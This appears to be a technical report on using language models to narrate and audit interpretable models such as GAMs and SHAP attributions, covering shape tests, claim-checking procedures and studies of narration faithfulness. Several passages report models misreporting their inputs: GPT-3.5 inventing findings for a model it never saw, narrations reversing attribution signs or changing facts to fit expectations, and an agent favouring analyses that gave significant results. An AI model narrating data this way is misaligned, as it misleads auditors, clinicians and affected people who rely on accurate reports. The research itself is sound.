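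With an additive model, pressure from the prompt can't change the numbers, because the analyst fits the graphs before the language model sees them, but it can change the interpretation. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), a prompt that asked for results supporting a hypothesis substantially changed Claude Code's final verdicts but didn't change its estimates as much. The same prompt had little effect on Codex, so an analyst can't assume that two language models will respond the same way.

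It would be more neutral to ask the language model to sort every graph into "expected", "surprising" or "can't tell", with a reason for each. The analyst can also mix in a few graphs that clinicians have approved. If the language model flags those as often as the others, its flags carry little information.

### Statistical tests for suspicious shapes

Before they used GPT-4, Lengerich and Caruana had worked with other researchers on a method that needs no language model, described in *Death by Round Numbers* and the 2025 study. They reasoned that treatment rules leave recognizable shapes in a graph of risk. Suppose risk would rise smoothly with creatinine if nobody were treated, and doctors start an effective treatment at a certain level. Risk then drops suddenly at that level if all doctors follow the rule strictly, but forms a hump if they follow it loosely. The researchers simulated eight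 combinations of treatment benefits and doctors' behavior, and all the resulting distortions were either jumps or changes of direction.

They designed a test for each. To test a jump, they replace the step in the graph with a straight ramp between the neighboring thresholds and compare how well the two versions explain the actual outcomes:

T = ℓ(step) − ℓ(ramp)

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to what happened to the patients. For example, suppose there are 100 patients just below a cutoff, of whom 20 died, and 100 just above it, of whom 10 died. The step predicts risks of 20% and 10%, and the ramp predicts 17% and 13%. T is then

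20 log(0.20/0.17) + 80 log(0.80/0.83) + 10 log(0.10/0.13) + 90 log(0.90/0.87) ≈ 0.73

The outcomes are therefore about twice as probable under the step as under the ramp, which is weak evidence for the step. With ten times as many patients and the same death rates, T would be 7.3 and the outcomes would be about 1,500 times as probable. So the test gives little weight to jumps in sparse regions, such as the jump at age 2.5 in the Titanic graph.

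To find changes of direction, the researchers look for thresholds where the slope changes sign. They keep the humps and ignore the valleys, because a valley usually marks a healthy range with danger on both sides. This rule would have excluded the U shape that GPT-4 flagged in the hematocrit graph.

These tests can control false alarms that are due to chance. Resampling the data gives a confidence interval for each test, but an audit of 18 graphs with 30 thresholds each involves 540 tests, and about 27 of them would look significant at the 5% level by chance alone. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a limit of about 0.00009 per test. The 100 resamples used in the study are far too few to measure such a small probability directly. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported.

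A jump can be both statistically solid and medically reasonable, so someone has to interpret the results. The researchers compared three sets of intensive care records from one hospital, together spanning three decades. The sharp rise in risk with blood urea nitrogen shrank over time. The fall in risk at very high sodium levels persisted, and the fall for creatinine became stronger in the newest records. Where treatment data was available, the use of particular treatments also changed at about the same levels. This is much better evidence for a treatment effect than GPT-4's list of possible causes, but it required additional data and a lot of expert work.

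Tests of shape also can't show whether the effect of a yes/no input is suspicious, because its graph has only two values, so it has no hump, and its only step is the effect itself. The asthma effect looks suspicious only to someone who knows that asthma should raise the risk. The tests don't find impossible values either. Lengerich and colleagues give the narrow range of problems the tests can find as a reason for using a language model. Ideally, the language model would find what the tests can't, but the published lists contain mostly humps and dips in measurements, which the tests can also find, and don't include the asthma effect.

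### Turning a criticism into a calculation

A language model can propose criticisms of a statistical model, and a program can check whether they are valid. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind, built with GPT-4 Turbo. The language model receives a description of the dataset and a statistical model written as code. It proposes summary statistics that might reveal a flaw and writes each one as a short program. For instance, if the statistical model assumes that counts follow a Poisson distribution, a useful statistic is the variance divided by the mean, which should be close to 1.

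The system then generates many artificial datasets from the statistical model and computes the statistic for each. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets whose statistic is at least as large as the one for the real data. If only 3 of 1,000 artificial datasets have a statistic that large, the real data would be unusual under the model. The system uses the Bonferroni correction to adjust the p-values for the number of proposals and discards the criticisms that aren't statistically significant after the adjustment.

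One experiment used synthetic data on radon in houses. The radon level depended on uranium in the ground and on the floor where it was measured, but the model being criticized left out the floor. The data also included the county and the soil type, which had no effect. Of 20 criticisms from *CriticAL*, five passed the test, and four of those identified the floor. A language model that criticized the same model without any tests gave generic advice, and revisions based on that advice often added every available input, including the county and soil type.

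Li and colleagues also counted *CriticAL*'s false alarms and the real flaws it found, counts that are missing for the pneumonia flags. They paired datasets either with the model that had generated them or with one that had a known flaw, such as a normal distribution for data with more extreme values than it predicts. The false alarm rate followed the chosen significance level, and at the same false alarm rate *CriticAL* found more of the real flaws than a fixed set of statistics did.

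But *CriticAL* checks for discrepancies between a model and its data. Like an accuracy score, it would miss the asthma effect, because that effect matches the data. It therefore can't replace a comparison with medical knowledge.

Its division of labor is still useful for checking flags. GPT-4's claim about very high heart rates could be turned into a short program that counts the patients between 170 and 200 beats per minute and the resampled graphs in which the risk is lower there than between 150 and 170. If the risk is lower in only 60 of 100 graphs, the fall is probably noise and no clinician needs to review it.

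Gunsilius and colleagues propose a newer check that relies on an agent's ability to start over without remembering anything, which a human analyst can't do. They rerun the agent on subsamples of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis. The multiplier λ is how often the agent chooses that analysis on subsamples where it looks favorable, divided by how often it chooses it overall. By Bayes' rule, if there is no real effect, the chance of a p-value at or below p, given that the agent chose the analysis, is about λp. In one application, GPT-6-Luna chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant, although it had explicitly tried to limit its own search. With that multiplier, a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes about 0.07, which is no longer significant at the 5% level.

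An auditor could adapt this by fitting the EBM to several subsamples and asking the language model for a new list of surprises each time. A surprise that appears in nearly every list is not due to chance, but it may still be a false alarm. If the language model has learned something false about blood pressure, it will repeat the error every time.

### Writing down expectations before looking

Gunsilius and colleagues note that specifying an analysis completely in advance would prevent this kind of selection but would also remove much of the flexibility that makes coding agents useful. For component graphs, the loss is small because the list of inputs is fixed and the number of shapes to expect is limited.

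Before anyone opens the graphs, a language model could write one line for each input. For a yes/no input, it would write whether a yes should raise or lower the risk. For a measurement, it would give the healthy range and which side of that range is dangerous. A program would then compare the lines with the graphs and list the disagreements. If the line for asthma were "raises the risk" but the graph had a value of −0.22, asthma would go on the list, however few patients have it and however low it ranks in importance.

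This separates wrong expectations from mistakes in reading the graphs, which the surprise prompt mixes together. The program makes no mistakes in reading the graphs, so a false alarm must come from a wrong expectation or from noise in the graph. A clinician can review 46 short lines in a few minutes, before seeing results that might influence the review, and would reject the line "high blood pressure is dangerous, low is not".

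Jumps, gaps and impossible values need their own rules, and some effects will have no clear expectation. The expectations must also match what a component graph shows, which is how much an input adds when all the other inputs stay the same. The pneumonia model also includes the number of diseases a patient has. If that number includes asthma, its graph already contains part of the danger of asthma, and the asthma graph shows only the remainder. That remainder could be negative even if asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so whoever writes the expectations needs the full list of inputs and their definitions.

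## Whether the narration follows the graph or the model's expectations

A language model's prior knowledge can help it notice a surprising effect, but can also lead it to misreport one. For example, it might write that asthma raises the risk of death when the asthma graph has a negative value.

High average accuracy can hide such errors. Suppose 3 of a GAM's 46 graphs are surprising, and a language model gets the direction wrong on 1% of the ordinary graphs and 30% of the surprising ones. It would be right about 97% of the time overall but misreport 30% of the graphs that the audit is meant to find. An auditor therefore needs to know the error rate on graphs that contradict expectations, separately from the overall rate.

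### Surprises without a model

A language model can also write a narration with no graph behind it. Lengerich and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that it would interpret a GAM of deaths among hospital patients with pneumonia. They asked for surprises, with the input, the range of values and a rating from 0 to 5, but they didn't provide a GAM. GPT-3.5 listed five surprises anyway:

| Input | Values | Rating | Invented finding |
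|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 18–30 and 70–85 | 5 | Death rate is higher or lower than at other ages |
| Length of stay | 1–3 days | 4 | Death rate is higher |
| Blood pressure | Extremely high or low | 5 | Death rate is higher |
| Season | Winter | 3 | Death rate is higher |
| Smoking | Current smokers | 4 | Death rate is lower |

Some entries look suspicious on closer reading. The age entry is almost impossible to refute because it doesn't give a direction. Length of stay is probably not an input, since the pneumonia data covers only the first 48 hours in hospital. But the smoking entry describes a risk factor that seems to protect patients, as in the asthma effect, and a reader could easily mistake it for a real finding.

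GPT-4 answered the same prompt by saying it couldn't see any graphs. It gave general advice on reading a GAM, with hypothetical examples, and asked for more details. The paper prints only one answer from each language model, so it isn't clear how typical either answer is.

As a control, an analyst can likewise ask the language model to guess the surprises before it sees any graphs. One of the surprises GPT-3.5 invented concerns blood pressure, which GPT-4 also flagged when it had the real pneumonia graphs. If a language model reports the same surprise with and without the graph, the graph may have contributed little.

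### Flipped graphs

Bordt and colleagues tested GPT-4 with graphs that contradicted well-known facts. In their model of survival on the Titanic, being female adds 1.397 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of survival by about four. GPT-4 described this correctly and connected it to the policy of evacuating women and children first. The researchers then swapped the values for men and women. GPT-4 wrote that being male contributed 1.397 and that being female lowered the odds. It called the result counterintuitive and suggested confounding as a cause, but didn't explain why the result was counterintuitive.

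They also altered a whole model of the Iris dataset, which contains measurements of 150 flowers. The model predicts whether a flower belongs to the species *Iris setosa*, which has short, narrow petals. GPT-4's first description matched the four graphs. When the researchers turned all four upside down, GPT-4 reversed every direction in its description, writing that *setosa* flowers tend to have longer sepals, narrower sepals, longer petals and wider petals.

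GPT-4 described the graphs faithfully but missed an error that affected the entire model. Turning every graph upside down in effect produces a model of flowers that are *not* *setosa*, so someone who knows the species would suspect a swapped label. The printed part of GPT-4's description recommends validation with biological knowledge, but it doesn't mention that the real species has the opposite features.

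These tests show that GPT-4 could follow the graph instead of its memory, but not how reliably it does so. Bordt and colleagues call the evidence "far from conclusive". Five correct directions out of five are compatible with a true error rate of up to 45%, even if the five are independent, and four of them came from a single answer. The Titanic graph was also easy to read, because it has two values with opposite signs. Finding a small dip in a long list of intervals would be a harder test.

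### Contamination and memorization

The researchers chose Iris because GPT-4 had seen the data in training and could draw on what it already knew. This overlap between training data and test material is called contamination. *Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and Caruana, 2024) distinguishes three forms of it. A language model may know facts about a dataset, such as the names of the inputs, it may have learned the relationships between the inputs well enough to make predictions, or it may have memorized individual rows.

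To test for memorization, they showed GPT-4 several consecutive rows from a random place in a file and asked it to reproduce the next row exactly. They also tested whether it could continue the file from its first few rows, which often appear in online tutorials. The table shows their results for the six datasets behind the 31 graphs in GPT-4's reading tests.

| Dataset | Knew the input names | Continued the first rows | Completed random rows |
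|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Titanic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diabetes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California housing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spaceship Titanic | No | No | No |
| Pneumonia | No | No | No |

Memorization can make a language model look much more capable than it is. After seeing 20 examples, GPT-4 predicted who survived the Titanic with 98% accuracy, while boosted trees trained on the full training data reached 84%. On the pneumonia data, GPT-4 reached only 81%. Since about 89% of the patients survived, predicting survival for everyone would probably have scored higher.

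In a follow-up, also called *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) made small changes to the data, such as altering unimportant digits and renaming inputs. The accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell by an average of 6 percentage points on memorized datasets and didn't fall on new ones. A correct narration of graphs from a public dataset may likewise come partly from memory. Changing the graphs, as in the Iris test, removes that advantage.

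A negative result in these tests is weaker evidence than a positive one. When asked directly for the input names of one credit dataset, GPT-4 replied that it did not know them, but it produced them after a better prompt. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) applied the same tests to other language models and found almost no memorization of the Titanic data, even though the dataset has been on the internet for years. The paper concludes that reproducing rows word for word is an unreliable sign of contamination.

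The pneumonia records have never been public, but papers about models of them have, and Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may have been trained on some of these papers. In the test without a model, GPT-4 gave September 2021 as the end of its training data. That data could therefore have included the 2015 paper that made the asthma effect well known, but not the 2022 preprint that described the fall in risk at high creatinine levels. GPT-4 flagged creatinine, and its published lists leave out asthma, so it doesn't seem to have been repeating what those papers said.

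That argument no longer works for current language models, which were probably trained on both papers and many discussions of them. If one of them flagged the asthma effect in this data, the flag might come from that training text. The pneumonia model is still a good teaching example, but it is now a poor test of whether a language model can find surprising effects. Auditors of unpublished models don't have this problem, although a language model's general knowledge of the subject can still distort its narration.

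### Reversed SHAP attributions

Researchers have tested narrations of SHAP attributions on a much larger scale than narrations of GAMs. Each attribution has a sign, so a narration can get the attribution's direction wrong in the same way.

*How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) introduced three measures of how faithful these narrations are. Rank accuracy is the share of inputs that the narration puts in the right order of importance, and sign accuracy is the share whose direction it gets right. Value accuracy is the share of mentioned input values, such as a loan's length, that are correct. A second language model extracts these claims from the narration so that a program can compare them with the prompt. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) builds this method into an automated checker.

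The researchers asked four language models to explain 60 predictions about football awards, credit risk and students' grades. Each prompt contained the four most important attributions and asked for a short reason why each input might have had its effect. They then repeated the experiment with every sign reversed and the order of importance inverted. Some prompts now implied, for instance, that scoring goals lowers a team's chance of winning a "man of the match" award. The table shows how often the narration contradicted the direction in the prompt or gave no clear direction. The ranges come from four runs.

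| Language model | True attributions | Reversed attributions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1–2% | 29–31% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1–2% | 24–27% |
| Mistral Large | 0–2% | 15–18% |

For the reversed attributions, these figures are the shares of inputs that the narration turned back to their original direction. Both columns cover the same language models and nearly the same task, so the difference most likely comes from the conflict with prior knowledge. An ordinary accuracy score would not have revealed this problem, since GPT-4o got about 98% of the signs right on the true attributions but misreported nearly a third of the reversed ones.

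In the student data, the language models most often got the direction of an effect wrong for the number of classes a student had failed in the past. The prompt required a reason, and it is hard to invent one for why more failures would help a student pass. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suggest that this requirement makes a language model depart from the data to keep the story plausible.

### Plausible falsehoods

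Reversed signs are artificial, but real models also contain effects that sound wrong. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) used true attributions from four datasets covering credit applicants, employees, school students and law school applicants. From each dataset they took 100 people for whom a random forest had predicted a bad outcome, such as failing to repay a loan. Five language models then wrote each person an explanation of at most 250 words, based on the person's data and the three most important attributions.

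| Language model | Values correct | Signs correct | Ranks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

The two smallest language models copied at least 92% of the values correctly but got about a quarter of the signs wrong. They could find the numbers in the prompt, so their main difficulty was working out what the numbers meant for the prediction.

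Most of the sign errors were what the researchers call *plausible falsehoods*, statements that sound reasonable but contradict the attributions. In 86% of the sign errors, the narration presented something in the person's favor as a reason for the bad outcome. The two small language models made this error on 51–59% of the favorable inputs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made it on 3%. GPT-4o mini was thus wrong on more than half of the favorable inputs, even though its overall sign accuracy was 71%.

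In the credit data, having no checking account, having no known savings and having a credit history labelled "critical" all lowered the predicted risk, though they seem like signs of higher risk. GPT-4o mini never described these effects correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 described them correctly 80–94% of the time, but their error rates of 6–20% on these inputs were still higher than their error rates across all inputs, which were 1.4% and 5.6%.

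In the employment data, the random forest predicts who will leave a company. Having one to five years of work experience counted in the employee's favor in every case. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. That belief is sensible for employees in general, but the random forest had learned something else from this data.

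Van den Bulck and colleagues also found errors with a different cause. The school data uses a low threshold, so a student with a 10% predicted risk of failing has to take extra classes. For a third of the students in the sample, all three attributions pointed toward passing, so the language model had nothing with which to explain the decision. Ministral and Mistral Large then presented strengths as weaknesses, for example by mentioning past difficulties to students who had never failed a class. In the employment data, GPT-4o mini sometimes changed the facts. It told employees who had offers from other companies that they had few offers, and then explained why this counted against them.

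### Unequal errors between groups

These errors affected some groups more than others, even where the language model treated everyone alike. In the employment data, 53% of the women had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of the men. Because GPT-4o mini nearly always misreported that input, it gave the right direction of the most important attribution for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. The figure was 34% for employees aged 21 to 30 and 67% for older employees.

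To test whether the language model was reacting to age itself, the researchers relabelled the young employees as older and left everything else the same. Accuracy fell only from 34% to 32%, so the cause was the work experience, not the age label. Removing age and sex from the prompt therefore wouldn't reliably prevent these errors.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant differences in faithfulness between groups, mostly because they made few errors. But faithful narrations can still differ between groups. In the law school data, 38% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's narrations for non-white applicants included a note that race and gender had played no role, compared with 12% for white applicants. Narrations with the note discussed fewer of the applicant's other characteristics because they were limited to 250 words.

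The study used one prompt template, and one language model extracted all the claims. In a manual check of 100 narrations, the extraction was completely correct for 94. The errors in the other six showed no pattern by group, so they are unlikely to explain the large differences.

### Why prior knowledge overrides the prompt

Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, studied this kind of conflict. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a statement about cause and effect, followed by a yes/no question. Accuracy was 90–100% when the statement agreed with common knowledge, but fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, when it didn't. In one example, they stated that heavy rain makes deserts expand and asked whether heavy rain helps cacti grow.

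To answer such questions, the language model has to replace one fact (what rain does to deserts) while still using another (cacti grow in deserts). Yamin and colleagues found that language models sometimes ignored the new statement and sometimes followed it too rigidly. They suspect this is partly caused by the later stages of training, which reward answers that agree with known facts.

Interpreting the asthma graph also requires both steps. The language model has to follow the graph, which shows that asthma lowers the predicted risk in this data. It then has to use the background knowledge that asthma is dangerous, or it won't suggest intensive treatment as the explanation. Reporting the direction takes only the first step, which may be why GPT-4 passed the flipped-graph tests. The 50% accuracy therefore doesn't measure how often a language model misreads a graph.

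Language models can also get plain lookups wrong. In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) changed facts about countries, football clubs and players in a database, then asked language models 214 matched questions about the original and altered versions. Accuracy differed between the two, which suggests that the language models sometimes answered from memory even when given the table. The task is close to reading a graph as text, although a language model might have memorized the original facts.

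Recent language models still have this problem. In *GDP.pdf* (2026), a benchmark of questions about professional documents, models tended to follow their prior knowledge when it conflicted with the document. Every language model asked about drilling a certain titanium alloy recommended a type of drill bit that the document advised against.

Asking the same question several times may not help much. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four language models on predicting the results of published policy studies. When the models had to predict the direction of a counterintuitive result, taking the majority of ten answers raised accuracy only from 69% to 72%, because the wrong answers were usually the same each time. The prompts did not contain the results, so the study measured false expectations, not misreading. But a misreading caused by a stable expectation would probably also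 repeat.

### What carries over to component graphs

A yes/no input in a GAM is the closest match to a SHAP attribution, because its graph reduces to one signed effect with a familiar name. Many of the 46 inputs in the 2015 pneumonia model were yes/no, including asthma, chronic lung disease and chest pain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 described the odd-sounding credit inputs correctly 80% to 94% of the time. At those rates, and if errors were independent, a language model would describe all three pneumonia effects correctly 51% to 83% of the time. GPT-4o mini never described the credit inputs correctly, so at its rate it would get none of the three right. These are rough estimates, since no one has measured the rates on such graphs.

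For a measurement such as age, a language model is less likely to describe a rising graph as falling, since that would contradict nearly all of the dozens of values in the list. It could more easily omit a small exception. If the risk falls over two intervals of a graph that otherwise rises, the expected description is still almost right. The SHAP studies can't measure this kind of error, because each attribution is a single number rather than a graph.

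Other differences probably make graphs safer to narrate:

- The prompt of Van den Bulck and colleagues told the language models not to mention the SHAP numbers. A narration of a graph can quote the value, as GPT-4 did with 1.397, and a reader who sees "asthma raises the risk (−0.22)" will notice the contradiction.
- Their language models had to justify a decision to the person it affected. A description of a graph has no bad news to justify, although this pressure would return if a clinician asked why one patient's predicted risk is so high.
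- An audit prompt usually mentions that some effects may be surprising. This might make a language model more willing to report them as they are, but it also encourages false alarms like the one about blood pressure.

The choice of language model seems to matter more than any of these. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made about one-twentieth as many sign errors as GPT-4o mini. It also cost 20 times as much per input token, which could be a serious expense for a bank that sends thousands of letters. The price difference hardly matters for an audit, because at the prices in the study, reading the encoded pneumonia model once would cost about 7 cents with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a third of a cent with GPT-4o mini.

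Organizations may also prefer a small language model because they can run it on their own computers to keep personal data private. This reason is weaker for a GAM audit, since the prompt contains graphs and no individual records. An interval with very few patients could still reveal something about them, so a hospital might want to remove or merge such intervals before writing the prompt.

The strongest current language models are newer than any in these SHAP studies and may well make fewer errors. In 2024, however, error rates were low on true attributions but high on reversed ones. A high score on ordinary graphs therefore does not show that a language model, even a new one, is following the graph rather than its own expectations.

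### Measuring the effect of expectations

An analyst can measure this effect by giving the language model four versions of each graph and asking only for the direction. The original graph and an upside-down copy each appear once with the input's real name and once with a neutral name, such as "x7", and no description of the dataset. Errors on the graphs with neutral names come mostly from misreading the numbers.

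In an invented example, the language model gets 1% of the directions wrong with neutral names, 1% wrong on the original graphs with real names, and 12% wrong on the flipped graphs with real names. The extra 11 percentage points are the effect of expectations.

Flipping a surprising graph makes it look normal. The flipped asthma graph would show a higher risk, as a doctor would expect. It is therefore better to group results by whether each graph matches expert expectations than by whether it was flipped. For inputs without a clear expected direction, neither version tests whether the narration follows the graph or the model's expectations.

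The test should cover as many graphs as possible. Even if a language model made no errors on 46 graphs that contradict expectations, its true error rate could still be about 6%. The analyst can reduce this uncertainty by adding graphs from other models in the same field or inventing plausible ones.

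## Checking a narration against the model

Tests with flipped graphs estimate how often a language model gets a direction wrong, but they don't identify the errors in a particular narration. Finding those requires checking each claim. For an additive model, a program can do most of this checking, because the fitted model stores the exact contribution of every input at every value. If a language model writes that the age contribution is highest above 88, a few lines of code can look up the values and check the claim.

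For a black box, a program could only compare the narration with an approximate explanation, such as SHAP attributions.

### The procedure

1. Split the narration into single claims. "Risk rises with age, particularly after 73" contains two.
2. Label each claim as a value, a direction, a threshold, a comparison or a cause.
3. Compute the right answer from the fitted model.
4. Accept the claim, send it back to the language model for correction, or delete it.
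5. Mark causal claims as impossible to check from the model alone, and pass them to a person who knows the field.

The program should use the original graphs, not the simplified text in the prompt, or it will miss anything that the simplification removed. It also needs definitions for words like "steadily" and "sharply". An analyst might define "steadily" as having no reversal larger than 0.05 and include that definition in the language model's prompt.

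If a narration gives the correct direction for an input's effect on the log-odds, that direction is also correct for the probability, provided the other inputs stay the same and the input has no pairwise term. Claims in percentage points depend on the whole model, so the program has to call the prediction function to check them.

### The Titanic age graph

Bordt and colleagues print the full age graph of their Titanic model, with the bounds for all 31 intervals, so anyone can try the procedure by hand. The table shows the results of checking six claims that a language model might write about the graph.

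| Claim | Type | What the graph contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival odds fall steadily with age | Direction | Rises at 16 of 30 boundaries | False |
| The highest value is 0.91, at ages 3.5 to 12.5 | Value | 0.910 in that interval | True |
| The largest jump is at age 2.5 | Threshold | From −0.308 to 0.839 | True, but may be noise |
| The graph dips between 43 and 46.5 | Threshold | −0.930 and −1.153, then −1.132 until 47.5 | Wrong endpoint |
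| Values are lower after 53.5 than from 2.5 to 17.5 | Comparison | At most −0.627, against at least 0.839 | True |
| Crews put children into the lifeboats first | Cause | Nothing | Not checkable |

The first claim is false even under a looser definition of "steadily", because six of the rises are larger than 0.1 and the rises add up to 3.3, compared with 3.9 for the falls. The comparison in the fifth row would be a good replacement, since it captures what the first claim was probably meant to convey. The gap of at least 1.466 means that the younger group's odds are more than four times as high when everything else is equal.

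The claim about the largest jump is correct, but the bounds on both sides of it are very wide. If w1 and w2 are the distances from each value to its bounds, a rough range for the jump is

1.147 ± √(w1² + w2²) = 1.147 ± √(2.156² + 1.357²) = 1.147 ± 2.547

The true jump could therefore be anything from a fall of 1.4 to a rise of 3.7. By the same calculation, none of the 30 jumps in the graph is clearly different from zero. The best supported is a fall of 0.702 ± 0.822 at 53.5.

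This formula assumes that the errors in neighboring intervals are independent. They probably aren't, because many of the same trees contribute to both, so the real uncertainty may be smaller. A program with access to the fitted model can avoid the assumption by computing the jump in each resampled graph and measuring how much it varies.

The dip in the forties needs similar care. Between 43 and 44.5 the bounds run from −2.148 to 0.288, so they include zero. Between 44.5 and 46.5 they run from −2.244 to −0.061 and just exclude it. Even there, the reduction in the odds of survival could be anywhere from 6% to 89%.

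A dip has to be lower than the values at nearby ages, so zero, which only marks the average contribution, is the wrong comparison. The value at 44.5 to 46.5 is 0.852 below the value at 47.5 to 50.5, with a rough uncertainty of 1.108, so the difference could be zero. The value at 44.5 to 46.5 is also the lowest of 31 intervals, and an analyst who picks the most extreme point after seeing the graph will often pick noise. The narration could fairly describe the fitted graph as lowest between 44.5 and 47.5, possibly by chance.

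### Extracting claims from prose

The program can only check claims it can recognize, and most narrations are free text. The automated checker in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* first uses a second language model to extract the claims. If any claim contradicts the SHAP attributions, the narrator revises the text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, two revisions reduced unfaithful narrations from 30 to 3 out of 100.

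The extractor itself made mistakes, mostly by flagging text that was arguably correct. Some of these mistakes came from vague wording. For example, if a narration calls three influences "slight", "minor" and "marginal", it isn't clear which matters most. A majority vote among five extractors improved the results for four of the five language models in the study.

This study's scoring counts a missing value as correct, so a narrator can improve its score by leaving numbers out. When the researchers added another language model to improve the flow of the text, 25 to 28 narrations were still unfaithful after the revisions. Some of its suggestions moved the text toward common sense and away from the attributions. Any editing should therefore happen before the final check.

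A language model could also judge the whole narration. *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three open language models on five kinds of explanation, including the importance scores of an EBM for wine quality. Without a check, 22% to 41% of the explanations contained errors. On explanations from the model that wrote most reliably, the best verifier agreed with the researchers' judgment 95.2% of the time, but its published scores imply that it accepted about 27 of the 209 faulty ones, or 13%.

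For component graphs, avoiding extraction is easier. The language model can first write each claim as a short record with the input, the interval, the type of claim and the number. Code checks the records, and the language model writes the prose from those that pass. An analyst still needs to check the final prose, but can compare it with a short list of verified statements.

### A reversed explanation of a loan decision

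Two audits from August 2026 show what such checks can catch and what they miss. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a system that predicts loan defaults and explains each prediction in words. The predictor is a black box, so they combined SHAP with LIME, another method for attributing a prediction to its inputs. They prompted Phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, with the four largest attributions and whether each one increased or decreased the risk. Phi-2 always output the most probable next word, so its answers involved no randomness.

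They audited one case in detail. The applicant was a 34-year-old renter who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a venture. The predicted probability of default was 94%.

| Input | Attribution | Phi-2's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.330 | Not mentioned |
| Renting | Positive | Raises the risk |
| Venture purpose | −0.072 | Raises the risk |
| Income | −0.057 | Raises the risk |
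| Age | −0.009 | Raises the risk |

Phi-2 reversed three of the four directions it stated and left out the size of the loan, by far the most important factor. The text was fluent and gave the right overall risk level, so a loan officer could easily have accepted it.

This is one case from a very small language model, and Pratama and Tseng say it can't establish a failure rate. They suggest auditing several hundred narrations to estimate that rate. Sign accuracy also varies greatly between language models, so the result is weak evidence about the models an auditor would use today.

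The precautions were also weaker than the paper's description suggests. The paper describes a prompt with instructions to translate the attributions and not to infer anything, but the printed template contains no such instructions. It includes a question about how the case compares with typical patterns, which encourages Phi-2 to use its prior knowledge. Age wasn't among the four attributions in the prompt, so at most two of the three reversals contradicted a direction that Phi-2 had been given.

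The case is still a good reason to check the output. Pratama and Tseng propose three automatic checks: every input in the text must come from the supplied list, every direction must match its sign, and the text must mention the most important input. This explanation fails all three. When that happens, they recommend replacing the text with a fixed template.

They also found that the sign for income was the same in only 53% of the applicants they examined, which they treat as evidence of instability. This could be normal in an additive model. A centred income graph that falls steadily would raise the predicted risk for about half the applicants and lower it for the rest. A claim about one person's income therefore has to use the contribution at that person's value, while a claim about income in general has to use the slope of the graph.

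### An audit that nearly every narration passed

*Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (Pan, Meng and Suk, 2026) reports a much larger audit. The researchers used data on 9,167 American students to estimate how much advanced math courses raise each student's chance of enrolling in a four-year college. They split each estimate into an average effect, contributions from the student's characteristics and a remainder. A large language model turned these numbers into narrations, and the researchers used about 7,300 of them to train a small version of Google's Gemma 4. The small model then had to produce the estimate, the breakdown and the narration from a student's characteristics alone.

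The audit has four layers:

- The stated contributions must add up to the stated estimate, and every number in the text must come from the breakdown. Each characteristic must appear with its value and signed contribution.
- The characteristics in the text must be ones that really influence the estimate.
- The recommendation must match the one that the original estimate implies, or the correct one in simulations.
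- A separate count covers students who would be harmed by the course but are advised to take it.

The researchers audited every narration in the training text and sent those that failed back for repair until they passed, so all of the training text passed. The published pass rate of 98.8% is for the small model's own narrations about 1,834 new students, without any repair. Most of the failures were minor, such as a word that contradicted the sign of a small contribution.

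However, this rate comes from comparing each narration with the breakdown that the small model wrote itself. The table shows both breakdowns for one student in the paper's worked example.

| | Original | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 0.2289 | 0.2289 |
| Joint effect of math achievement and school climate | −0.0156 | +0.0731 |
| Single characteristics, combined | −0.0184 | +0.0373 |
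| Remainder | +0.0201 | −0.0101 |
| Estimate | 0.2150 | 0.3292 |

The small model reversed the joint effect and described it as the strongest reason for the student to benefit. Its numbers still add up, partly because the remainder can make up any difference. The arithmetic check only shows that the numbers are consistent with one another.

An auditor of an additive model can avoid this problem by taking the contributions directly from the fitted model. The intercept and all the terms add up exactly to the prediction in log-odds, so an error can't be dismissed as an unexplained remainder.

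Errors in the estimates themselves are harder to avoid. In simulations with known true effects, the researchers trained the small model once on those effects and once on realistic estimates of them. It never named an irrelevant characteristic after training on the true effects, but 26% of the characteristics it named after training on the estimates were irrelevant, close to the 25% in the narrations it had learned from. Yet 99.8% of its narrations passed the first layer in both cases.

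The recommendations were worse. In a simulation where 97% of students benefited, the small model trained on estimates recommended the course to every student it would clearly harm. The estimates themselves already favored the course for 93% of those students. On the real data, the model's recommendations agreed with the original ones for 98.1% of students, but only because it recommended the course to everyone, including all 34 students whose original estimate was negative.

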